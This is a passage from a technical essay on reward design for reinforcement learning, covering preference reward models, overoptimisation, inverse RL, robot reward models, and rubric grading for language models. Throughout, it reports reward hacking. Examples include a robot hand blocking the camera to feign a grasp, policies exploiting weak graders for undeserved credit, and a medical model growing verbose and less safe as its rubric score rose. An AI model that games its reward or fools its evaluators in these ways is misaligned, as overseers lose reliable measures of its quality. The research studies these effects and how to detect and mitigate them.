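Soft-TAC did clearly better in Gran Turismo 7, where each agent had to drive 552 different cars. It also reduced the average number of incomplete laps from 11.0 to 1.2. In this experiment, training adjusted only the weight for progress along the track, which has a default of 1.0. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0, and cross-entropy set it to 0.5.

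A program had labelled these pairs by lap time, so the labels contained no human mistakes. Cross-entropy did badly because the reward ranked some pairs wrongly, and those pairs cancelled out the effect of the others on the weight. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that some reward fits every correct label. Soft-TAC did better because its slope is small on badly ranked pairs. A designer could also have found a better weight by trying a few larger values, with one training run for each.

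Experts ranked driving recordings from aggressive to timid, which gave 118 pairs. In the aggressive reward, the weight on overtaking was 2.7 with Soft-TAC and 1.4 with cross-entropy. In the timid reward, the collision penalty was 2.4 with Soft-TAC and 0.8 with cross-entropy. The two Soft-TAC agents drove very differently, but the only significant difference from the cross-entropy agents was that the aggressive Soft-TAC agent left the track more often.

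### The settings of a reward model

People need clips long enough to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per comparison, though less informative per frame. Shortening clips to less than one or two seconds didn't make people much faster at comparing them. Lee and colleagues also got better results with longer clips than with single steps.

The designer also has to decide which pairs to show. A common method trains several reward models and picks the pairs on which they disagree most. A 2017 study found that this made the results worse on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that the method beat random choice for a four-legged robot but made no difference on two simpler tasks. Random choice is therefore a reasonable place to start.

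The retraining schedule needs at least two settings: how often to ask people for comparisons and how many pairs to show them each time. *SENIOR* has five settings for its schedule and stored data. The people labelling also have to keep to the schedule. In the 2017 experiments, progress on the Hopper task was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule.

The reward model's network needs tuning too. For Lunar Lander, Muslimani and colleagues searched over 18 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Such a search takes fairly little compute because a program can check each reward model against the labels without training a policy. Choosing the network's size is harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that larger reward models for language tasks gave better results, but that with fewer than about 2,000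 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance.

Another setting controls a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. This penalty is common with language models, which can already write well before reinforcement learning begins. The reward for a response becomes:

reward-model score − β·ln(new probability / starting probability)

The formula compares the response's probability under the current policy with its probability under the starting policy. If training makes a response 20 times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio is 3.0, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the current policy's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

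In effect, β is another reward weight, and people tune it the same way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested six values of β on each of two small language models. Across the paper's four models, the chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 0.1. Changing how long the reward model trained required tuning β again.

### Reward model overoptimisation

The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation. As training raises the model's score, true quality usually improves at first but can later decline, a pattern that researchers call overoptimisation. An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. Suppose a language model can give three answers:

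| Answer | Probability | True quality | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but overrates the rare one. A simple way to optimise against it is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The averages are then:

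| Answers per question (n) | Reward-model score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

With four answers, the reward model usually chooses between A and B, and using it helps. With 100, C is among the answers 87% of the time, and the reward model picks it whenever it is. The reward-model score alone would show steady improvement.

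Gao and colleagues measured the full curve in 2022. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the human judges and supplied labels for training smaller reward models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these formulas, with constants a and b fitted to the data:

- Best-of-n sampling: d·(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

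With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n gain peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and falls to zero at 16. In general, best-of-n loses all its gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 7.4 times. More labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings.

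*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning formula to them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

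Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more optimisation extra labels allow. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found the best amount of optimisation for each. With M comparisons, the highest gain in gold score closely followed:

a + b·√(ln M)

By this formula, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons brings 41% of the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. The pattern held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Their theory suggests letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many labels would justify raising it by about 2.3. These results also come from a gold model instead of people, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy, so the exact numbers may not carry over to a robot.

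The warning sign is a reward-model score that keeps rising while people no longer prefer the newer behaviour, which fresh comparisons can reveal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* measured every 50 training steps how often the reward model agreed with a gold model on the current policy's responses. If agreement falls to 50%, the reward model is no better than chance. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) checked 10% of training samples against a gold model. This took about 30,700 checks over 600 steps, far more than most teams could ask people to make.

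*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists averaging several reward models and collecting new labels as the policy changes among possible remedies. Neither helps when the behaviour fools the people judging it. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot put its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More labels from the same camera would have repeated the mistake, so the researchers added thick lines to the image to help people judge depth.

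### Whose time the labels take

Researchers disagree about whether comparisons save human effort or pass it on to annotators. The backflip is evidence that they save it, and labelling also takes less expertise than writing a reward. The contractors in 2017 received only one or two sentences about each task. In Lunar Lander, the weights that Soft-TAC learned from one person's 148 comparisons did about as well as weights that practitioners tuned by hand with the alignment score, and significantly better than weights tuned without it.

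Learning a reward usually requires hundreds or thousands of comparisons, which Luu and colleagues describe as an unsustainable burden. Earlier studies of simulated robot arms typically used up to 10,000. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons take about 11 hours to label. Binary judgements are quick, but *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that each provides little information, so a system needs more of them.

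Annotators may also have to stay available during training. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it impractical to ask a person for feedback in every round. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. A user drives a car in a learned simulator for a few minutes, then compares clips from those drives in a single session. The user can also say that a choice was about safety. That preference can then count as 100% certain, and an ordinary one as 75%, so the reward model learns a larger difference in return for safety-related choices.

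Label counts are an unreliable guide to how much work people must do. Many counts come from experiments where a program that knows the true reward supplies the labels, and a project with such a reward would hardly need labels. In the 2017 robot tasks, human labels were mostly between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's, so a team relying on a program's count may need twice as many. The time per label also varies. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that asking people to compare two videos on several criteria takes less time per label than asking for a single preference.

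Whether comparisons save time therefore depends on how long it would take to write the reward by hand. At four seconds per comparison, the two hours that OpenAI's team spent writing its backflip reward would have been enough for 1,800 comparisons, twice as many as the robot needed in 2017. For a robot-arm task with 10,000 comparisons, collecting them would save time only if writing the reward took more than 11 hours. Comparisons could still save money if the annotators earn much less than the engineer.

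## Taking the reward from demonstrations or a ready-made model

A person who can do a task well can demonstrate it instead of comparing clips. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the recorded demonstrations are close to the best possible behaviour, and training then maximises that reward. Since 2025, teams working with robot arms have also been able to download reward models that other researchers trained on many robots and tasks. These models may need no new demonstrations.

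### Many rewards fit the same demonstrations

Demonstrations rule out some rewards but leave infinitely many that fit. Suppose an expert steers the delivery robot and always takes the safe trip A, which scores 7, instead of trip B, which scores 8 − w. Any collision weight w above 1 fits this choice, whether 1.5 or 1,000. A reward of 0 for everything also fits, because it makes every trip equally good.

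Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, narrows the choice by assuming that experts usually pick good trajectories but sometimes pick worse ones. In its simplest form, the assumption is:

P(trajectory) ∝ e^R

R is the trajectory's return. Many sets of probabilities would reproduce the expert's average energy use and collision rate. The method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, so it adds no preference that the data don't support. When the reward is a weighted sum of signals, this choice leads to the formula above.

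With only two possible trips, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If the expert takes trip A nine times out of ten, the returns must differ by ln 9 = 2.2, so w is 3.2. If the expert never takes trip B, the best-fitting w grows without limit, so the designer has to add a penalty for large weights.

A real robot has too many possible trajectories to solve for w directly, so the algorithm adjusts it in small steps:

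w ← w + η·(policy's collision rate − expert's collision rate)

This is almost the multiplier update from constrained training, with the expert's collision rate as the limit. But the algorithm has to train a policy on the current weights to measure that policy's collision rate, so each step of the search contains a training run. At 15 minutes a run, 50 steps would take 12.5 hours, and at 24 hours a run, 50 days. Starting each run from the previous policy shortens it.

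Demonstrations also take work. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, point out that most inverse methods need expert demonstrations of the specific task, and new ones whenever the task changes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, describe expert recordings with hesitations, overshoots and recoveries from failed attempts. The maximum-entropy assumption allows for occasional slips, but if every operator pauses before grasping an object, the learned reward may favour the pause.

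### A style reward from 4.5 seconds of a dog

Adversarial methods avoid the nested loop by training the reward and the policy together. A network called a discriminator learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the policy gets more reward when the two are harder to tell apart.

Adversarial motion priors apply this idea to the style of a movement and use an ordinary reward for the task. The method came from computer animation, and Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) tried it on a four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*. They used 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning. Other researchers had already recorded it, so the team only had to convert the dog's movements to the robot's joints.

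The discriminator receives two successive states and learns to output D = 1 for the dog and D = −1 for the robot. The style reward is:

style = max(0, 1 − 0.25·(D − 1)²)

A discriminator output of 1 gives a reward of 1, an output of 0 gives 0.75, and an output of −1 gives 0. As the robot becomes more dog-like, the discriminator has to rely on subtler differences, so the reward keeps changing during training. This can make training oscillate, so the researchers added a penalty to the discriminator's loss to reduce the oscillation.

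They compared the style reward with 13 hand-written style terms from earlier research, including terms for torque, collisions and sudden changes of action. A third policy had no style reward. All three policies also earned reward for following speed and turning commands. The table gives results in simulation. Cost of transport is power divided by the product of weight and speed.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed: dog data | Speed: 13 terms | Speed: no style | Cost: dog data | Cost: 13 terms | Cost: no style |
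|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 14.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1.37 | 8.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 6.05 |
| 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 5.18 |

The policy without a style reward followed speed commands best, but it did so by vibrating its legs violently, which would have damaged a real robot. The other two were about equally accurate, with an average error of 0.06 metres per second. The policy trained on dog data was always a little too slow, and the 13-term policy was always a little too fast. The dog data reduced the cost of transport by 21% to 32%. Retuning the 13 terms to save energy might have closed some of that gap.

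On the real robot, the policy trained with the dog data changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, although nobody had written a reward for changing gait. Training took 16 hours on one V100 graphics card.

The designer still has to set one important weight, the balance between the task reward and the style reward. Escontrela and colleagues weighted the task reward at 0.35 and the style reward at 0.65, and they give no results for other ratios. Suppose the robot is commanded to run at a speed that the dog never ran at. It can move exactly like the dog at the wrong speed, which earns a style reward of 1 and a task reward of 0.5, or move less naturally at the right speed, which earns a style reward of 0.7 and a task reward of 1. With the paper's weights, the first option scores 0.825 and the second 0.805, so the robot learns to run at the wrong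 speed. With equal weights, the second option wins by 0.85 to 0.75. A designer can find such a problem by testing the trained policy on commands outside the range of the data.

The method also needs recordings of a body similar enough to the robot's. Recordings of dogs suit a four-legged robot, but no animal moves like Tachyon 3, which has six extendable legs on wheels. And the style reward doesn't make the robot perform a particular movement at a particular time. For that, a policy has to follow each recorded clip directly, as AMOR's did.

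### Dense rewards from success labels

A discriminator can also learn from the robot's own attempts. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, start with a sparse reward of 1 for success. They sort past attempts into successes and failures and train a discriminator to tell which group a state and action came from. If f is the predicted probability of the successful group, the reward at each step is:

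sparse reward + λ·ln(f / (1 − f))

The logarithm is 1.39 when f = 0.8, 0 when f = 0.5, and −1.39 when f = 0.2. The algorithm cuts off values beyond a limit β so that one very confident prediction can't dominate. It updates the discriminator and the policy after each attempt.

Tsao and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic environment, any policy that maximises the reward with these bonuses also maximises the original reward. This holds even though the bonuses can add up to more than the reward for success, which might seem to favour hovering in a promising position forever. With λ = 0.1 and f = 0.8, for example, an agent earns 0.14 per step and passes the reward for success after eight steps. In the proof, they count visits separately for each step of the episode. Successful attempts might pass through a position at step 10, but an agent still there at step 50 no longer resembles them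 and loses reward. And if an action led to success once, the agent can succeed from there again.

That last point doesn't hold when luck affects the outcome. A clumsy grasp that happened to work once may earn a bonus although it usually fails. The method used in practice also replaces exact counts with a neural network's estimates, so the proof doesn't fully cover it. In experiments, Tsao and colleagues fine-tuned existing robot policies and found that a large general-purpose one improved about twice as fast with the added reward as with the sparse reward alone. On some real tasks, the policy learned only when the reward was added.

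The method needs no demonstrations or hand-written progress terms, but it adds two settings, λ and β. It also needs some successes to learn from and a success label for every attempt, either from a person or from a detector like those that coding agents have built. A policy that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts.

### Reward models for many robots

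General-purpose robot reward models are vision-language models fine-tuned on robot recordings. They take a video and a written instruction and estimate how much of the task the robot has completed. The main difficulty is that most public recordings show successes, so training on them alone does little to teach a model to give low scores.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of robots completing tasks into examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets partial credit if the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is changed to cleaning the pot. The resulting training set has 45,072 examples with scores from 1 to 5, including some real failures that people had scored. In a test with their smaller model, removing the artificial failures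 raised the average error from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

Their larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 0.67 points on 2,831 examples that people had checked. This was the lowest error among the 22 models they tested, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, a general model from 2025. But its error ranged from 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings to 1.39 on a two-armed robot.

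RoboReward gives one score at the end of an attempt. Robometer estimates progress at every frame, along with the probability that the task is finished. For expert recordings, Liang and colleagues assumed steady progress, so the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. This assumption doesn't suit a failed attempt, which may advance and then fall back, so they used failures only in comparisons, where the model learns which of two videos does the task better. A program made these pairs by matching successes with failures, swapping instructions or playing part of a video backwards.

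This let them train on about a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. In tests on robots and scenes outside the training data, the model's ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts had a Kendall's tau of 0.64, which means it ordered 82% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Training with progress targets alone gave a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons made from successes raised it to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

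But scores and comparisons can contradict each other. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini produce both for the same videos, and the scores and comparisons conflicted on 20% of pairs. They trusted the comparisons and changed the scores as little as possible to remove the conflicts. Suppose the comparisons rank four videos from worst to best, but their scores in that order are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The method averages the two out-of-order scores to 2.5 and rounds up, giving 1, 3, 3 and 5.

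Their model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 181,692 examples. It scored 78.0 out of 100 on a mixed test, about the same as GPT-5 mini (78.1) and well above RoboReward's model of the same size (67.8). Most of this gain came from the broader training data. The same model without corrected scores already reached 77.1, so the correction mainly made its answers more consistent. Its agreement with people was still moderate, with a rank correlation of 0.42 for scores and 0.55 for comparisons.

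### Policies trained with these models

Each figure in the table is a success rate over 20 attempts on a real robot arm. The results for the first two tasks come from Lee and colleagues, who used the larger RoboReward model, and those for the last two come from Liang and colleagues, who used the smaller one.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
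| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | – | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | – | 90% |
| Take a bowl out of a dish rack | 20% | 55% | 85% | – |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% | – |

With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general robotics model from 2025, the first two success rates were only 10% and 45%. The reward model's accuracy therefore matters, but 20 attempts are too few to measure small differences, so the gaps between RoboReward and human labels could be due to chance.

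RoboReward's model did worse on the bowl task because it often gave the top score for moving the wrong object, which also ended the attempt early. TrustRoboReward has less evidence behind it. Wang and colleagues used it to improve a model that generates videos of robots, and judges preferred the result to one trained with RoboReward in about 69% of 68 comparisons. That doesn't show how well a robot would learn from TrustRoboReward.

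These experiments compare the models with each other, with sparse rewards and with human labels. None of them includes a dense reward carefully tuned by an expert, so they don't show whether a ready-made model can match one. In simulation, policies learned two to four times faster with a version of Robometer trained on related tasks than with a sparse reward. A hand-written distance term might have done the same, at least where the simulator reports every object's position. Those positions are harder to get on a real robot, so a model that needs only a camera is more useful there.

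### The time each call adds

A dense reward from Robometer can require one model call per step, while RoboReward requires one per attempt. Suppose a call takes a tenth of a second. Robometer's training run on the bowl task lasted 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, and scoring every step would take up to 17 minutes. Liang and colleagues avoided most of the delay by calculating rewards in the background and adding them to the stored data afterward. RoboReward's runs lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt, so they needed at least 86 calls, or about nine seconds.

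Large reward models can be too slow for training in fast simulation. The dog-like robot learned from 4 billion steps, and scoring them one after another at a tenth of a second each would take almost 13 years. Large reward models suit real robots and policies that already work sometimes, where a few thousand steps are enough.

### Checking a new task

Training Robometer took four H200 graphics cards about two days, or roughly 190 GPU-hours. That is a lot for one task but less than two GPU-hours per task across a hundred tasks. A team that downloads the finished model skips this training but still has to test whether the model works on its own task.

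Li and colleagues tested several reward models on 30 successful and 30 failed attempts at precise tasks. Robometer classified all 30 successes correctly, but only 6 of the failures. If a policy succeeded in 20 of 100 attempts, then at those rates Robometer would also count 64 of the 80 failures as successes, and about three quarters of the apparent successes would be false. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which estimates progress from recordings of the task itself, and Robometer might have done better with a cut-off chosen for these tasks. But a team that uses a downloaded model unchanged would face the same problem.

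Some errors are predictable. A camera doesn't show contact forces or whether a grip is secure, so the model may not detect a bad grasp until the object falls. Gemini Robotics-ER gave full marks to one attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to another that opened it. The wording of the instruction also affects the estimate. On a coffee-making task, Robometer's progress estimate stalled with a short instruction and rose steadily with a detailed one, so the instruction becomes another setting to tune.

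A sensible check is to record successes and failures with the robot's own camera and compare the model's scores with a person's. The failures should include near misses and attempts with the wrong object. Scoring thirty failures without a mistake is encouraging, but the model's true error rate on failures could still be as high as 10%. As with any learned reward, someone should also keep checking samples during training.

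If the model fails the check, further training can help. Liang and colleagues used one graphics card to train Robometer on about 11,000 more recordings of 16 tasks, which raised its Kendall's tau on those tasks from 0.44 to about 0.79. The underlying vision-language model reached only about 0.1 after training on the same recordings, so most of the benefit depended on starting from Robometer.

For a single short task, having a person label the attempts may take less work than using a ready-made model. Even if the monkey task took 200 attempts, labelling them at five seconds each would take about 17 minutes, and somebody often has to be there anyway to put the objects back. A ready-made model saves more work when a team has many tasks, or when the robot can reset the scene and practise overnight.

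## Checkers, rubrics and reward models in language model training

A language model's output is already text, so a program can sometimes compare it with a known answer, without the camera or other sensors needed to reward a robot for success. Researchers call rewards from such a program verifiable rewards. Many requests, such as those for medical advice or a short story, have no single correct answer. For these, a developer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade responses, or train a reward model on comparisons between responses.

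| Source of reward | What people build | What people maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Questions with known answers or tests, and a program to check them | Fixes for loopholes, and harder questions as the model improves |
| Rubric | Criteria, their weights and instructions for the grading model | Criteria for newly discovered faults, and checks on the grader |
| Reward model | Thousands of comparisons and a trained network | New comparisons as the policy changes, and retraining |

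### DeepSeek's choice

The company DeepSeek used checkers to teach reasoning to the models it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained the first, R1-Zero, on maths, programming and logic problems. To reward accuracy, a program compared final maths answers with the correct ones and ran test cases on code. The model received a second reward, with equal weight, for putting its reasoning between the required tags. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a maths competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

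Training took 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, about 5.3 million in total. Even at four seconds per response, a person would have needed about 5,900 hours to judge them all.

DeepSeek said it didn't use a neural reward model on these problems because it had found such models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process.

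DeepSeek used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety when training its finished model, R1. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference. The team also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour long ones. The safety model was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

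DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from the Codeforces website.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, and neither of its rewards discouraged this. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language consistent but made the model slightly worse at coding. Rules also couldn't check every answer, so when DeepSeek later collected worked examples for R1, it had DeepSeek-V3 compare some answers with reference answers.

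### Turning a policy into rules

A rubric can start from the instructions that a company would otherwise give its annotators. OpenAI tried this for safety in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), splitting a policy into true-or-false statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true. The reward was the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness plus a weighted sum of 18 to 23 numbers based on these probabilities.

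Nobody had to choose the weights by hand. For each prompt, a language model wrote four responses of known quality, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with forbidden content. A program then adjusted the weights to reduce this loss for each pair:

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If a polite refusal scores 3.4 and a judgmental one scores 3, the loss is 0.6, and the program increases the penalty for judgmental language. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Most of the human work went into the grader's instructions, which the researchers tuned by hand on 518 responses they had labelled themselves. The grader also had to be a capable model, since the largest one was right about 94% of the time and the smallest about 44%.

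The table shows how people rated the trained models. The F1 score combines the first two columns.

| Training | Responses without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Training with the rules gave a clearly higher F1 than training with human comparisons, but its lead over helpfulness training alone could be chance. The benefit is easier to see on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, where the share of acceptable responses rose from 69% with helpfulness training alone to 96% with the rules.

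Human comparisons also caused problems that the table doesn't show. The first model trained on them refused every safe request in the test because the data had too few examples in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal, and the team had to fix the data. In another experiment, some annotators preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Relabelling the comparisons would take much longer than writing a one-sentence rule about this.

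### A rubric for every question

A safety policy applies the same few rules to many requests, but the criteria for a good medical answer vary by question. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

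They found that such weights can be difficult to tune. They got better results overall by showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which leaves the weighting to the grader. This also takes fewer judgements. With 16 responses to a question and ten criteria, checking each criterion separately takes 160 judgements, while scoring whole responses takes 16. However, a developer can no longer see exactly why a response scored badly.

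In one experiment, the researchers trained models on 3,500 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and tested them on another 1,000.

| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Grader without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
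| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics therefore worked about as well as the doctors' own, provided the model could see a good answer first. If a doctor needed ten minutes per rubric, writing 3,500 of them would take more than 580 hours. But somebody still has to supply the reference answers. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how rubrics written without them tend to reward general qualities such as clarity and leave out points critical to the task.

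### How often models exploit the grader

A rubric's scores also depend on the model that applies it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met and had three frontier models regrade them. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

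| Questions | Wrong new credits, weak grader | Wrong new credits, strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

The weak grader had looked much better before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the three frontier models on 83% of criteria and gave undeserved credit on only 10%. Training then reinforced whatever responses earned credit, including those credited by mistake. A developer who tests a grader only on the starting model's responses will therefore underestimate the problem. Regrading a sample of criteria newly marked as met during training is a better test.

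Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when a response met only half of a two-part requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or mentioned only the right general topic.

A strong grader can't make up for a poor rubric. Even when the model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

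*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on medical rubrics. The model's score on detailed HealthBench criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A language model did the grading in both cases. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria. Adding up the rubric criteria into one score may be part of the cause.

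Suppose a rubric has six equal criteria, four about handling an emergency and two about comfort. An answer that meets only the four emergency criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67. Another answer leaves out the call for an ambulance but meets the other five, and scores 5/6, or 0.83. If the four emergency criteria count only when the answer meets all of them, the second answer drops to 0.33 and the first stays at 0.67.

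The researchers' method, ProRubric, groups criteria in this way and adds a condition that makes a whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the detailed score to 35.0 and the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. The untrained model scored 54.1 on the doctors' criteria, so grouping repaired only part of the damage. Simply shortening the answers by 42% had almost no effect.

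The problem could be detected before training. When the researchers edited the original model's answers, naming one more item without analysing it raised the ordinary rubric reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A few hundred such edits cost far less than a training run. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates a similar test by simulating how a policy might exploit a rubric, then repairs the rubric before training.

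Another remedy is to change the rubric during training. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight and the older ones share the rest equally, so with five criteria each older one gets 1/8. A frozen copy of the original model compares responses in pairs, and a response's reward for each criterion is the share of other responses it beats.

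People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, training on a fixed rubric levelled off at a win rate of 55% to 65%, while the new method reached about 75% after 1,300 steps. The new method also improved the HealthBench result by 14.6%. The fixed-rubric version used scores instead of comparisons, so the gap can't be attributed to the changing criteria alone.

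The method needs no human labels or stronger grader, but it needs more grading. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so ten criteria take 280 comparisons per question, while grading each response separately takes 80 checks. A designer also has to choose the order of the criteria and how long to wait before adding the next one.

### When a short wrong answer wins

Developers often combine checkers with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites research in which this combination worked better than either alone. If developers also want responses to be short, safe and properly formatted, they need weights again. Even DeepSeek's equal weights are a choice, because if correctness and format are each worth 1, a right answer in the wrong format scores the same as a wrong answer in the right format.

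Length is especially awkward because hard questions need longer reasoning. A simple reward gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts λ for every token, the small unit of text that a language model reads and writes:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward with λ = 0.0001 | Reward with λ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Right, moderately hard question | 12,000 | −0.20 | 0.40 |
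| Right, very hard question | 25,000 | −1.50 | −0.25 |

With the larger penalty, a quick wrong answer scores higher than the right answer to either question. Halving the penalty fixes this for the moderately hard question but not for the very hard one. In general, a wrong answer scores higher if it is more than 1/λ tokens shorter than the right one, which is 10,000 tokens with the larger penalty and 20,000 with the smaller. A small enough λ would make the right answer score higher on both questions, but it would also weaken the incentive to be brief on easy questions, where most of the reasoning may be unnecessary.

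In *e1*, Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of penalty with one that adapts to the question. To let users control how much a model reasons, they included in each prompt the number of points a correct answer was worth, from 1 to 5, and set the penalty per token to λ divided by that number. With λ = 0.0001, answers got shorter and more accurate, but the number of points did not affect their length. With λ = 0.001, the points had some effect, but answers averaged fewer than 2,000 tokens on every test and accuracy fell sharply. At that setting, a right answer scores lower than a wrong one that is more than 1,000 to 5,000 tokens shorter, depending on the points.

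Their adaptive method instead gives a reward of 1 only to correct answers below a length limit:

limit = r × 2.5 × average length of the correct answers so far

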